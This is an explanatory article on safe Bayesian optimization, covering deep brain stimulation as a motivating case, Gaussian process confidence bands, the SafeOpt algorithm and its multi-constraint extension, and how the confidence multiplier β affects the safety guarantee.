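# Safe Bayesian optimization and exploration under unknown safety constraints

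## Searching for the best setting when some tests cause harm

Safe Bayesian optimization is a family of methods for finding the best setting of a machine, experiment or therapy by trial when some trials could do damage and nobody knows in advance which. After each trial, the method updates a statistical model of how the system responds. The next trial may use only a setting that the model predicts, with high confidence, will meet a safety limit. Engineers have tuned quadrotors, rotary drives and legged robots this way, according to the review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema et al., 2026).

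Deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, is a simple example of this difficulty. A surgeon implants an electrode in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain, and its current relieves the patient's stiffness. Too much current spreads into neighbouring tissue and causes slurred speech, tingling or muscle contractions. In *Analysis of patient-specific stimulation with segmented leads in the subthalamic nucleus*, Nguyen, Djilas and colleagues (2019) tested nine patients during the operation. They raised the current in steps of 0.2 milliamperes (mA) until the stiffness in the patient's hand was gone, then kept raising it until an unwanted effect persisted. With current flowing in all directions from the electrode, one woman lost her stiffness at 0.8 mA and slurred her speech at 1.1 mA. One man needed 1.8 mA for full benefit, and another reached 4 mA with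 no lasting ill effect.

The limits also vary within one patient, depending on the direction of the current. In one of the four patients in *Directional Local Field Potentials in the Subthalamic Nucleus During Deep Brain Implantation* (Nguyen, Schüpbach and colleagues, 2020), current towards the midline of the brain began to help at 1.0 mA and to harm at 3.4 mA, while current towards the back and outer side began to help at 1.6 mA and to harm at 2.3 mA.

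The surgical team found each limit by crossing it. That may be acceptable when the harm is slurred speech in a supervised patient, but Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025) point out in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* that slightly too much current in the wrong place can also start a seizure. Climbing in small steps also takes too many tests when a clinician can vary frequency, pattern and location as well as current, because ten values for each of the four make 10,000 combinations.

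### The problem in symbols

Write x for a setting, f(x) for the benefit it brings and g(x) for a measured quantity that must not fall too low, such as a score for clear speech. The safety threshold h is the lowest acceptable value of g. An evaluation is one run of the real experiment at a chosen setting, and it returns noisy readings of f and g. The task is to

maximize f(x), while g(xₜ) ≥ h at every evaluation t = 1, 2, 3, …

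The formulas for f and g are unknown, so the evaluations used to find the best setting must also show which settings are safe. When several kinds of harm matter, each has its own function and threshold, as in the general definition that Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021) give in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*. Sometimes the same function measures both performance and safety. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, which introduced the SafeOpt algorithm, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) sought the highest f(x) under the condition that f never drops below h.

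Sui and colleagues apply the threshold in g(xₜ) ≥ h to the true value behind the noise, whereas Stenger and colleagues apply it to the noisy value of each run. If the noise comes from the measuring instrument, harm depends on the true value. If the patient's response itself varies between runs, a setting with an acceptable average can still cause harm in some of them.

Safe search is impossible without assumptions, because any untried setting might be disastrous. Safe methods therefore start from a seed set of one or more settings already known to be safe, and assume that similar settings give similar results.

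### Bayesian optimization step by step

Bayesian optimization, the method underneath, suits problems in which every evaluation costs a lot of time, money or material. It replaces most of the expensive evaluations with calculations on a cheap model. Ordinary Bayesian optimization, with no thought for safety, runs as a loop:

1. Evaluate a handful of settings spread over the whole range.
2. Fit a probabilistic model to all readings so far.
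3. Use the model to score every candidate setting with an acquisition function, a formula for how useful an evaluation there would be.
4. Evaluate the setting with the highest score, add the reading to the data and return to step 2, until the budget runs out.

Step 1 alone rules out the ordinary method for hazardous equipment, because it scatters tests over settings nobody knows anything about. A safe method starts with the seed set instead.

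The model is nearly always a Gaussian process, which all but one of the 110 hardware studies reviewed by Stenger and colleagues used. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and it gives a predicted value and a standard deviation at every setting. Its main component is the kernel k(x, x′), which sets how strongly the model correlates the values at two settings. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation falls with distance.

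Suppose that T evaluations have produced the readings y = (y₁, …, y_T), each with independent Gaussian noise of variance σₙ², and that the model assumes an average of zero before it has any data. The prediction μ(x) and the variance σ²(x) are then

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ² I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ² I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here k(x) is the list of kernel values between x and each tested setting, K is the table of kernel values between the tested settings, and I is the identity matrix. The prediction is a weighted sum of past readings, with more weight on readings from nearby settings. The variance starts at k(x, x), its value before any data, and shrinks as tests accumulate around x. The second formula does not include the readings y, so for a fixed kernel, a good result and a bad result at the same setting reduce the uncertainty by the same amount.

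A small example shows how these formulas turn into a safety decision. Take a kernel with variance 1 and length scale 1, noise variance 0.01 and a safety threshold of 0. One evaluation at x = 0 returned a reading of 2. With a single data point the matrices collapse to ordinary numbers:

μ(x) = 2 k(x, 0) / 1.01 and σ²(x) = 1 − k(x, 0)² / 1.01

The confidence band at x runs from μ(x) − βσ(x) to μ(x) + βσ(x), where the multiplier β, here 2, sets its width. The rule certifies a setting as safe when the lower end of the band is at or above the threshold.

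| Setting x | Predicted value | Standard deviation | Lower end of band | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 0.10 | 1.78 | yes |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.48 | 0.79 | yes |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 | −0.39 | no |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 | −1.98 | no |

At x = 1 the model predicts a value well above the threshold, but the setting is not certified because the only reading, one length scale away, leaves too much uncertainty. The farthest certified settings are at about x = ±0.82.

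Suppose the next test is at x = 0.8, where the lower end of the band is barely positive (0.06), and it returns 1.5. With two data points, the formulas give a predicted value of 1.27 and a standard deviation of 0.17 at x = 1. The lower end of the band there rises from −0.39 to 0.93, so x = 1 joins the certified settings without being tested.

The certificate is only as reliable as the kernel. With the same data but a length scale of 2 instead of 1, the first reading alone would have certified x = 1, with the same lower bound of 0.79 that x = 0.5 has in the table.

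### Why an ordinary acquisition function breaks the limit

Acquisition functions trade off exploitation (testing where the model predicts good results) against exploration (testing where it is uncertain). The simplest is the upper confidence bound, μ(x) + βσ(x), which scores each setting by the best value it might plausibly have. This β controls how much the search explores and need not equal the β that sets the safety margin, although papers use the same letter for both. Expected improvement scores a setting by the average amount by which its value would exceed the best value so far, counting a shortfall as zero. Thompson sampling draws one random function from the Gaussian process and tests the setting where that function peaks. Entropy-based rules pick the test that should most reduce uncertainty about the optimum. Stenger and colleagues report that comparisons on controller tuning have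 not found any acquisition function to be consistently best.

None of these scores includes a safety threshold. In the worked example, if the same function measures both benefit and safety, the upper confidence bound with β = 2 is highest at about x = 0.83, just outside the range certified as safe. The rule selects this setting because uncertainty raises its score, but that uncertainty also prevents the setting from being certified.

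Sui and colleagues saw the same thing in a replay of real film ratings, with the threshold set at the average of all ratings. For one user, they began with *Return of the Jedi*, which that user had given the top mark. The upper-confidence-bound rule recommended a film below the threshold on its fourth try, while SafeOpt's first four recommendations all scored above it. Across the test data, the upper-confidence-bound rule also broke the threshold much sooner than the two safe methods did, though the safe methods made unsafe recommendations on rare occasions.

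### Four problems that are easy to confuse

Papers on optimization under constraints use "constrained", "feasible" and "safe" loosely, and Stenger and colleagues fault earlier reviews for conflating the variants. The useful distinction is whether the search itself may break a constraint.

| Problem | What must hold | May the search break a constraint? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | The final setting satisfies every constraint | Yes | A controller whose overshoot matters only once it is in service |
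| Crash-tolerant | The final setting runs to completion with high probability | Yes, but a failed run returns no measurement | An unstable controller that forces the operator to stop the run |
| Violation-budget | Violations stay within a fixed number or rate | Yes, until the budget runs out | A test campaign with a few spare prototypes |
| Safe | Every evaluation satisfies every constraint, with high probability | No | A reactor that must never exceed a critical temperature |

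Constrained Bayesian optimization often breaks the constraint on purpose. As Amini, Vannieuwenhuyse and Morales-Hernández (2024) explain in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization*, a test on the wrong side of the boundary helps to locate the boundary. A widely used score in this setting multiplies expected improvement by the probability that the setting satisfies the constraints:

score(x) = EI(x) × Pr(g₁(x) ≥ h₁) × Pr(g₂(x) ≥ h₂) × …

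In the worked example this probability is about 93% at x = 1, so the score there would fall by only 7% and the search might well test that point. That is a reasonable risk for a controller in simulation. With a patient, however, ten independent tests, each with a 93% chance of staying within the limit, would break it at least once about half the time.

Crash-tolerant methods have a different problem, missing data, because a failed run shows that a setting was bad but not how bad. Some engineers replace the missing value with a fixed penalty, but a poorly chosen penalty creates a sharp jump in a function that the Gaussian process assumes is smooth. Others train a separate classifier to predict failures, or fill the gap with a pessimistic prediction from the Gaussian process. All of these approaches steer later tests away from the failure region, but only after at least one run has failed there.

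A violation budget falls between the constrained and the safe problem. Kim and colleagues treat it as the general case. The search is allowed a limited number of failures, and once it has used them up, it has failed and must stop. A budget of zero gives the safe problem. A positive budget makes sense when the harm from each failure is known and tolerable, as when a simulation crashes.

Only the safe formulation suits a hard safety requirement, where a single violation could injure someone or destroy the equipment. Even then, the methods promise safety only with high probability, and only if the model's assumptions hold. It also helps to sort the constraints before starting. Kim and colleagues separate feasibility constraints, whose violation makes a setting useless but has no serious consequences, from safety constraints, whose violation breaks the apparatus or kills a person. A setting can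 satisfy either kind and violate the other. Treating every feasibility constraint as a safety constraint would rule out much of the search space without making the search safer.

### Before SafeOpt

Bayesian optimization goes back at least to Harold Kushner's work of 1964, and it reached robot hardware in 2007, when Daniel Lizotte and colleagues used it to tune a robot's gait. Safe exploration developed separately, in control engineering and in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial which actions to take and each action changes the state of the system. Sui and colleagues trace it through work by Hans and colleagues in 2008, Gillula and Tomlin in 2011, and Garcia and Fernandez in 2012. That same year, Moldovan and Abbeel confined the learner to behaviour that could, with high probability, recover from any state it visited. Such methods cover more situations than tuning a fixed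 setting does, but Sui and colleagues note that a feasible safe policy may not exist and that the algorithms are far more complex and have no guarantee of convergence.

In 2015 two groups used Gaussian processes to study the simpler case. Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, sought an accurate model of machines such as combustion engines and gas turbines, not their best settings. Their method separates safe from unsafe regions with a Gaussian process classifier, picks the most informative measurements by an entropy criterion, and gives an upper bound on the probability of failure. They tested it on balancing an inverted pendulum. SafeOpt, by Sui and colleagues, also searches for the best setting. Sui and colleagues assumed that an evaluation leaves the system unchanged, so only the next setting has to be certified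 as safe.

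## How SafeOpt certifies settings and enlarges the safe set

The 2015 SafeOpt algorithm fits the same kind of Gaussian process as the worked example, but uses the confidence band only at settings it has already certified. It certifies new settings around them using a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast f can change per unit of distance. If f is at least 2 at some setting and L is 1, then f is at least 1 everywhere within one unit of it, whatever the Gaussian process predicts there.

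Sui and colleagues' algorithm takes five inputs: a finite list D of candidate settings, a Gaussian process (its kernel and noise level), the constant L, the seed set S₀ and the safety threshold h. A single function f measures both performance and safety.

### The algorithm line by line

Before any evaluation, the algorithm attaches an interval C₀(x) to every setting. For a seed the interval runs from h upwards, because somebody already knows that the seed is safe. For every other setting it is the whole number line. Round t then begins by computing the confidence band from the readings so far and intersecting it with the interval from the round before:

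Qₜ(x) = [μₜ₋₁(x) − βₜ σₜ₋₁(x), μₜ₋₁(x) + βₜ σₜ₋₁(x)]

Cₜ(x) = Cₜ₋₁(x) ∩ Qₜ(x)

Here β is the whole multiplier, which Sui and colleagues write as √β. The lower and upper ends of Cₜ(x) are lowₜ(x) and highₜ(x), and its width is wₜ(x) = highₜ(x) − lowₜ(x).

The intersection matters because a new reading can push the lower end of a band down. In the worked example, the band at x = 0.8 had a lower end of 0.06 before the test there. Had the test returned 0.1 instead of 1.5, the new band would have run from −0.07 to 0.33, and on that band alone the setting would have lost its certificate. If both bands contain the true value, so does their overlap, which runs from 0.06 to 0.33. With intersection, the lower ends never fall and the upper ends never rise. An empty overlap would show that at least one of the bands had missed the true value.

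The next line enlarges the safe set:

Sₜ = all x′ in D for which some x in Sₜ₋₁ has lowₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

Here d(x, x′) is the distance between settings x and x′. If x is certified, so is every setting within (lowₜ(x) − h)/L of x. Since lowₜ(x) never decreases as t grows, the safe set never shrinks.

Two subsets of Sₜ matter for the choice of the next evaluation. The potential maximizers are the certified settings that could still turn out to be the best:

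Mₜ = all x in Sₜ with highₜ(x) ≥ the largest lowₜ(x′) over all x′ in Sₜ

A setting drops out of Mₜ once its most favourable plausible value is below the least favourable plausible value of some other certified setting. The expanders are the certified settings whose evaluation might allow new settings to join:

Gₜ = all x in Sₜ for which some x′ outside Sₜ has highₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

SafeOpt identifies expanders by applying the certification rule with the upper end of the confidence interval in place of the lower end. Expanders are the settings that would let SafeOpt certify at least one new setting as safe if their true value were as high as the interval allows.

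SafeOpt then evaluates the member of Mₜ or Gₜ with the widest interval, adds the noisy reading to the data and starts the next round. This rule also balances improving the result against enlarging the safe set, without a separate weight or parameter. Early in a run, the setting with the widest interval usually lies at the edge of the safe set.

Mₜ and Gₜ can only shrink while the safe set stays the same, because the intervals only narrow, but both may grow again when new settings join the safe set. At any moment, the algorithm's answer is the certified setting whose interval has the highest lower end. The user can stop once the interval of every setting in Mₜ and Gₜ is narrower than a chosen accuracy ε.

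### A run that never reaches the best setting

A hypothetical example has 21 settings from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.5, a threshold of 0, L = 1 and a single seed at x = 1. The true function, which the algorithm is not given, is 2.1 at the seed and 2.3 at x = 1.5. It then falls to 1.1 at x = 3, 0.4 at x = 4 and −0.3 at x = 5, before rising to its maximum of 3 at x = 9.

Before any data, the lower end at the seed is the threshold itself. Its reach is therefore zero, and the first evaluation has to be at the seed. The run then continues like this:

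| Evaluated setting | Lower end afterwards | Distance it can certify | Safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 to 3 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 to 4 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 to 4 |

After the evaluation at x = 4, the nearest uncertified setting is 4.5, half a unit away, and a lower end of 0.3 is too low to certify it. SafeOpt may still evaluate x = 4 again, because it remains an expander while its upper end is at least 0.5. The true value there is 0.4, so repeated readings eventually bring the upper end below 0.5, and x = 4 stops being an expander. The remaining evaluations go to the potential maximizers, and the run ends at x = 1.5 with a value of 2.3, without evaluating x = 9.

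The setting x = 4.5 is safe, with a true value of 0.05, but no certificate reaches it. A finer grid would let the safe set expand closer to the point near 4.57 where f crosses the threshold, but the search still could not cross the dip. If x certifies x′, the same inequality certifies every setting on the straight line between them, so a single step cannot jump over an unsafe setting. With two or more parameters, the search can sometimes go around an unsafe region if a path of settings with enough safety margin leads past it.

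### The safely reachable set

How much could any careful search have certified from that seed? Sui and colleagues answer with a reachability operator. Suppose that evaluations can pin down f to within ε at every setting in a set S. One round of certification then extends S to

Rε(S) = S together with all x in D for which some x′ in S has f(x′) − ε − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h

Applying the operator to S₀ repeatedly until it adds no new settings gives the safely reachable set R̄ε(S₀). The benchmark for SafeOpt is f*ε, the highest value of f in this set. The global maximum is not a fair benchmark because it may be impossible to reach through successive safety certifications starting from S₀.

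In the example, R̄₀(S₀) contains the nine settings from 0 to 4. With ε = 0.3, the reachable set ends at 3.5, because the remaining margin of 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45 is too small to certify the next setting. The seed affects the reachable set far more than the accuracy does. Starting from x = 9 with the same function, constant and threshold, the reachable set runs from 5.5 to 10, which includes the best setting and none of the settings the first run explored.

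*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) criticizes SafeOpt and related algorithms because their safe set is not guaranteed to grow to include the true optimum. It proposes an algorithm that avoids this problem by requiring a seed set rich enough to support the necessary expansion. For linear constraints, the number of seeds needs to grow only in proportion to the number of parameters. SafeOpt can start from a single seed, but it may never reach the global optimum. An engineer with one working controller may have no choice, but an engineer who knows of two quite different safe settings should supply both.

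Sui and colleagues add that no algorithm that can learn f only to within ε can establish that a setting outside R̄ε(S₀) is safe. This holds when the Lipschitz constant is the only way to infer f at one setting from its value at another. A Gaussian process also models how f curves, so its confidence band can sometimes certify a setting that the Lipschitz rule cannot.

### What the theorem guarantees

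The guarantee, which Sui and colleagues call Theorem 1, rests on these assumptions:

- D is finite.
- f changes by at most L per unit of distance, and L is known.
- The RKHS norm of f, a measure of how rough f is relative to the chosen kernel, stays below a known bound B.
- The noise averages zero given everything observed before, and never exceeds a known limit.
- The seed set is not empty, and f(x) ≥ h at every seed.
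- βₜ follows a formula that depends on B, on the number of readings and on the failure probability δ that the user accepts.

The problem statement also assumes that f does not change during the search and that the experiment runs at exactly the chosen setting.

Under these assumptions two things hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Every evaluation is safe: f(xₜ) ≥ h for all t. And from some finite round t* onwards, the algorithm's current answer has a value of at least f*ε − ε. The round t* is the smallest whole number for which

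t* / (β² γ) ≥ C (|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε², with C = 8 / log(1 + σₙ⁻²)

Here |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of settings in the reachable set, and β and γ take their values at round t*. The quantity γ is the largest amount of information about f that t* readings could provide. For common kernels, γ grows much more slowly than the number of readings.

The number of rounds t* is finite, but it can be so large that the formula is unsuitable for planning a test campaign. In the nine-setting example, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 1,730. Even if β stayed at 2 and γ were only 1, t* would be more than 6,900. By comparison, sixteen readings at each of the nine settings, 144 in all, would bring the standard error of each average down to 0.025.

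### Why the proof works

Sui and colleagues outline the argument, and Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2021), in *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, follow the same outline in a complete proof for a more general algorithm. It has five steps:

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every confidence band contains the true function at every setting and in every round. Everything after this step is ordinary logic, with no further appeal to probability.
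2. Safety follows by induction. The seeds are safe. If x is safe and lowₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, then f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ lowₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, so x′ is safe too.
3. While the safe set stays the same, SafeOpt keeps evaluating the most uncertain member of a shrinking collection. The readings can provide only a limited amount of information, so the widest interval must fall to ε after a finite number of rounds.
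4. At that point, suppose that one more application of Rε would still add a setting x′. Some certified x then satisfies f(x) − ε − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h. Because highₜ(x) is at least f(x), x is an expander, and its interval is therefore no wider than ε. Its lower end is then at least f(x) − ε, which is enough to certify x′. So either the safe set grows, or it already contains all of R̄ε(S₀).
5. The safe set can never grow beyond R̄₀(S₀), which is finite, so expansion stops. The best certified setting is a potential maximizer, its interval is no wider than ε, and the algorithm's answer has a lower end at least as high. The answer is therefore within ε of the best.

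Safety depends only on the first two steps, which do not involve the rule for choosing among certified settings. Any rule that stays inside Sₜ is therefore equally safe under the same assumptions. The choice of rule affects only how far the safe set grows and how soon the search finds a good setting.

The safety guarantee depends mostly on step 1. If the band misses the true function at a certified setting, the chain of inequalities in step 2 fails, and an unsafe setting can enter the safe set with a certificate that looks valid.

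### Tests on synthetic functions and film ratings

The 2015 experiments compared GP-UCB, SAFE-UCB and SafeOpt. GP-UCB is the ordinary upper-confidence-bound rule, with no safety threshold. SAFE-UCB applies the same rule but chooses only among the settings in Sₜ. SafeOpt certifies settings in the same way as SAFE-UCB, but it considers only potential maximizers and expanders, and it chooses the one with the widest confidence interval instead of the one with the highest upper bound. Either change may explain a difference in results between SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB.

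For the synthetic test, Sui and colleagues drew 100 random functions from a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel, on a 50 × 50 grid of settings. For each function, they picked 100 random safe settings and used each as the only seed for a separate run of 100 evaluations. They estimated L from the slopes of several functions drawn from the same process. They scored performance by the gap between the best value found so far and the best value in R̄₀(S₀).

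On average, SafeOpt closed more of this gap than SAFE-UCB did. In some runs SAFE-UCB got stuck at a local optimum because it never evaluated the settings at the edge of the safe set, which perform only just above the threshold but would have allowed it to enlarge the set. GP-UCB ended with a negative gap because it could find better values outside the reachable set, but it made a number of unsafe evaluations in the process. SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB hardly ever went below the threshold.

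The functions came from the same process that the algorithms used as their model, so the kernel was correct. The result confirms that the method behaves as the theorem predicts when the assumptions hold, but it doesn't show what happens when they fail.

Sui and colleagues also ran a harder test on film ratings, using the MovieLens-100k data, which contain ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people. They factorized the table of ratings from some of these people to learn 20 numerical features for every film. They modelled a new person's ratings as a Gaussian process with a linear kernel over those features. The algorithms could recommend only films that the person had rated, and received the real rating after each recommendation. Each run lasted up to 300 recommendations.

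Sui and colleagues scored the runs both with and without stopping an algorithm at its first film below the threshold. Stopping left GP-UCB the least time to explore. When algorithms could continue after violations, GP-UCB covered practically the whole reachable set, but its recommendations had a lower average rating and a wider spread of ratings than those of the two safe methods. SafeOpt reached slightly more films than SAFE-UCB.

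The film test cannot show which method optimizes faster, because ratings take only whole values from 1 to 5 and all three algorithms soon found a film with the top attainable rating. The test also cannot show why SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB made rare unsafe recommendations. The theorem allows a violation with probability δ, but the violations could also occur because a linear model of human taste is only approximately right. The third test in the paper replayed muscle responses to spinal cord stimulation in rats.

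### Certification from the confidence band alone

Setting the Lipschitz constant L too high slows the search, and setting it too low makes the certificates invalid. In the worked example, the lower end of the band at x = 0 was 1.78. That single reading would certify every setting within 1.78 of x = 0 if L = 1, within 0.89 if L = 2, and within 0.59 if L = 3. L = 1 certifies the most settings but is the least trustworthy of the three, because a function drawn from that Gaussian process is steeper than 1 at any given point about a third of the time.

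Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, removed the constant and certified each setting from its own band, as in the worked example:

Sₜ = all x in D with μₜ₋₁(x) − βₜ σₜ₋₁(x) ≥ h

The kernel already limits how quickly f is likely to change, and Berkenkamp and his co-authors argue that engineers find a kernel easier to specify than a separate constant.

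Without L, expanders need a different definition. The modified algorithm tests a certified setting x by adding an imaginary noise-free reading there, equal to the upper end of the band at x, and recomputing the Gaussian process. If any new setting then passes the certification rule, x is an expander. Testing every certified setting this way is slow, but SafeOpt evaluates only the candidate with the widest band. The algorithm can therefore check only the settings whose bands are wider than that of every potential maximizer, in order of decreasing width, and stop at the first expander.

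The modified algorithm also does not intersect successive confidence intervals, so a setting can lose its safety certificate after a low measurement. In practice, the threshold must be below the seed's measured performance. If the two are equal, the lower confidence bound falls below the threshold near the seed, and no neighbouring setting can join the safe set.

With this change, Berkenkamp and colleagues still prove that every evaluation is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, if the band has the width that the theory requires and the seeds stay in the safe set throughout. The proof does not cover their flights, where they fixed β at 2. They could not prove that the algorithm still explores the whole reachable set.

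Step 4 of the proof shows why. With a Lipschitz constant, measuring f precisely at one setting is guaranteed to certify every neighbour within a known distance. The band alone gives no such guarantee. In the worked example, repeating the test at x = 0 forever would still leave a standard deviation of 0.80 at x = 1. If the true value at x = 0 is 2, the band's lower end at x = 1 would stay near −0.38, about where it was after one reading. Only tests closer to x = 1 can certify it, and the proof doesn't ensure that the algorithm will find suitable ones.

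Sui and colleagues had already described a compromise in which a setting joins the safe set if either the lower end of its own band or the Lipschitz rule puts it above the threshold. A version of Theorem 1 still holds, but its bound on t* is worse because it uses the number of settings in all of D instead of the number in the reachable set, since the band may certify settings outside the reachable set. The algorithm may still expand faster in practice. Setting L to infinity switches off the Lipschitz rule, so the algorithm relies on the band alone.

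More recent work tries to recover the missing near-optimality guarantee. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) changes the benchmark by defining the reachable set as the settings one could reach from the seed under every well-behaved Gaussian process. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) keeps a continuity argument in the proof but derives it from the RKHS norm, which also limits how far f can change between two settings. Its theorem covers both safety and near-optimality. However, a finite stopping time would require the band's multiplier to grow slowly enough with the number of readings, which the paper does not prove.

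### Several constraints, separate from the objective

Treating low performance as the only danger works when bad results and harmful results are the same, but performance and safety often conflict. A robot's shortest path may pass close to an obstacle, so a good score for path length comes with a high risk of collision. In a quadrotor test that limited only the tracking error, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig had to abort the run after a serious crash.

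SafeOpt-MC extends SafeOpt to multiple constraints by giving each hazard its own function g₁, …, g_q, shifted so that every threshold is 0. Each evaluation returns q + 1 noisy readings, one of f and one of each constraint. A single Gaussian process models all of them, taking the function's index as an extra input. The kernel can include a component that f and the constraints share, so that a reading of performance also narrows the confidence band of a related safety measure.

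The algorithm changes in three places:

- A setting joins the safe set only if every constraint certifies it. Different constraints may rely on different certified neighbours.
- The potential maximizers depend on f alone, whereas a setting is an expander if a favourable reading of any one constraint could extend that constraint's certified region.
- SafeOpt-MC evaluates the potential maximizer or expander with the widest interval for any of the functions, including f.

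Suppose the one-dimensional run has a second constraint with the same L and a lower end of 0.8 at x = 1. This constraint certifies settings only up to 1.5. The first constraint would have allowed settings up to 3, but the safe set ends at 1.5 because a setting must be certified for every constraint.

Widths are hard to compare across functions with different units, such as a tracking error in metres and an angular velocity in radians per second. If the widths were compared directly, the function with the largest numbers would receive most of the evaluations. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest dividing each width by the variation that the kernel expects for that function, or rescaling the data beforehand.

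This extension keeps both halves of the theorem, unlike the removal of the Lipschitz constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, every evaluation satisfies every constraint. After a finite number of rounds, the answer is within ε of the best value in the reachable set, which now contains only settings that all constraints can certify. The formula for t* is the same except that γ counts (q + 1) readings per round. This larger γ loosens the bound, since the readings from one round all come from the same setting and are not the most informative ones possible. A user can combine the two modifications by certifying each constraint from its own band, but the combined algorithm has a proof only of safety, not of complete exploration.

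Berkenkamp and colleagues also let the safe set depend on a context, a condition that the user can measure but the optimizer does not choose, such as a robot's battery level. A second kernel describes how strongly results in one context predict results in another. Tests at one battery level can then certify settings at a similar, untested level. The guarantee carries over provided every context that arises has at least one certified setting. If a context has none, the algorithm has to stop and ask an expert for a safe setting.

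## What the safety guarantee rests on

SafeOpt's safety guarantee holds only if the confidence band always contains the true function, so the multiplier β must make the band wide enough. Mathematicians have derived several formulas for β, but most users choose a small round number instead.

### Every setting and every round

The standard deviation of a Gaussian process describes the uncertainty at one setting at a time. If the true function were a random draw from the process, an interval of ±2 standard deviations would have about a 95% chance of containing its value at any one setting. For 20 independent settings, the chance that all the intervals contain their values is about 39%. Correlation between neighbouring settings raises this chance, but a band that covers all settings at once with 95% probability must still be wider than one that covers a single setting.

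The same problem arises over time, because each new reading produces a new band that could miss the true function. The 2015 SafeOpt intersects successive bands, so one overoptimistic band can leave a setting wrongly certified as safe for the rest of the run. SafeOpt also chooses each setting based on earlier noisy readings, so a formula for β that assumes a test plan fixed in advance doesn't apply.

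A further difficulty is that the 95% figure is an average over all the functions that the process could produce, whereas an engineer or a surgeon faces one particular function. That function stays the same however often someone repeats the search, and only the noise varies. If it is steeper than the kernel suggests, the band may miss it in nearly every run. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, therefore state the requirement for a fixed f:

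Pr[ |f(x) − μₜ(x)| ≤ βₜ σₜ(x) for all x in D and all t ≥ 1 ] ≥ 1 − δ

The probability here concerns only the noise.

### Formulas for β

The standard formulas all assume that the RKHS norm of f is at most a known number B. For a function built from copies of the kernel, f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + α₂k(x, x₂) + …, the squared norm is the sum of αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs i and j. The norm grows with the height of the function and with its steepness relative to the length scale. With the kernel of the worked example, the function 2k(x, 0) peaks at 2 and has norm 2, the smallest possible for any function that reaches that height. A function that falls from 2 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 0.5 has a norm of at least 4.25.

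Sui and colleagues took their formula from a 2010 analysis by Srinivas and colleagues:

βₜ = √(2B² + 300 γₜ ln³(t/δ))

Here γₜ is the maximum information gain, which also appears in the formula for t*. Its exact definition is

γₜ = the largest value of ½ ln det(I + K/σₙ²) over all choices of t settings

Here det is the determinant, and K is again the table of kernel values between the tested settings. In the worked example, where σₙ² is 0.01, one reading provides ½ ln 101, or about 2.3 units of information. A second reading at the same setting adds only about 0.3, while one far away adds another 2.3.

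The constant 300 makes the band from this formula too wide to be useful in practice. With δ = 0.01, β exceeds 250 after a single reading, which would put the lower end of the band at x = 0 below −20, even though the reading there was 2.

Chowdhury and Gopalan published a much tighter formula in 2017:

βₜ = B + R √(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

The noise must have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. Any zero-mean noise that always stays between −R and R qualifies. The first term covers how far a function of norm B can be from the prediction even when the readings are exact, and the second covers the noise.

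In this version, the user must give the Gaussian process a noise variance σₙ² of at least 1, however precise the instrument is. In the worked example, one reading would then leave a standard deviation of 0.71 at the tested setting instead of 0.10. The information gain is also hard to compute, because it is a maximum over every possible test plan.

Fiedler and colleagues use a formula that follows from a doctoral thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori. It replaces the maximum with the information in the readings that the search has actually taken:

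βₜ = B + (R/σₙ) √(ln det(I + K/σₙ²) + 2 ln(1/δ))

They also give a version that doubles the log-determinant, which makes the band somewhat wider and no less safe. Either version can be computed directly from the data.

Suppose the noise in the worked example never exceeds 0.1, so that R = 0.1, and that δ = 0.01. The true value at x = 0 is 2, so B must be at least 2. Even with B = 2, the sound value of β after the first reading is about 5.7. That reading certified settings out to ±0.82 when β was 2, but it certifies them only out to ±0.32 with the sound value.

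### What happens when β is fixed at 2

Implementations avoid this drawback by fixing β in advance. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2 for their quadrotors, and later robotics work used 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no earlier implementation of a SafeOpt-type algorithm that used a sound value of β.

They first tested the band by itself on 100 random functions of norm 10, defined on the range from −2 to 2 and generated with a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of about 0.14. For each function they simulated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings and fitted a Gaussian process with the same kernel. With β = 2, the function left the band at one or more points in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation was 3,882, so the failure rate varied widely between functions. All the readings lay between 0 and 1. In the rest of the range the band extends only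 to about ±2, whereas a function of norm 10 can reach values as high as 10.

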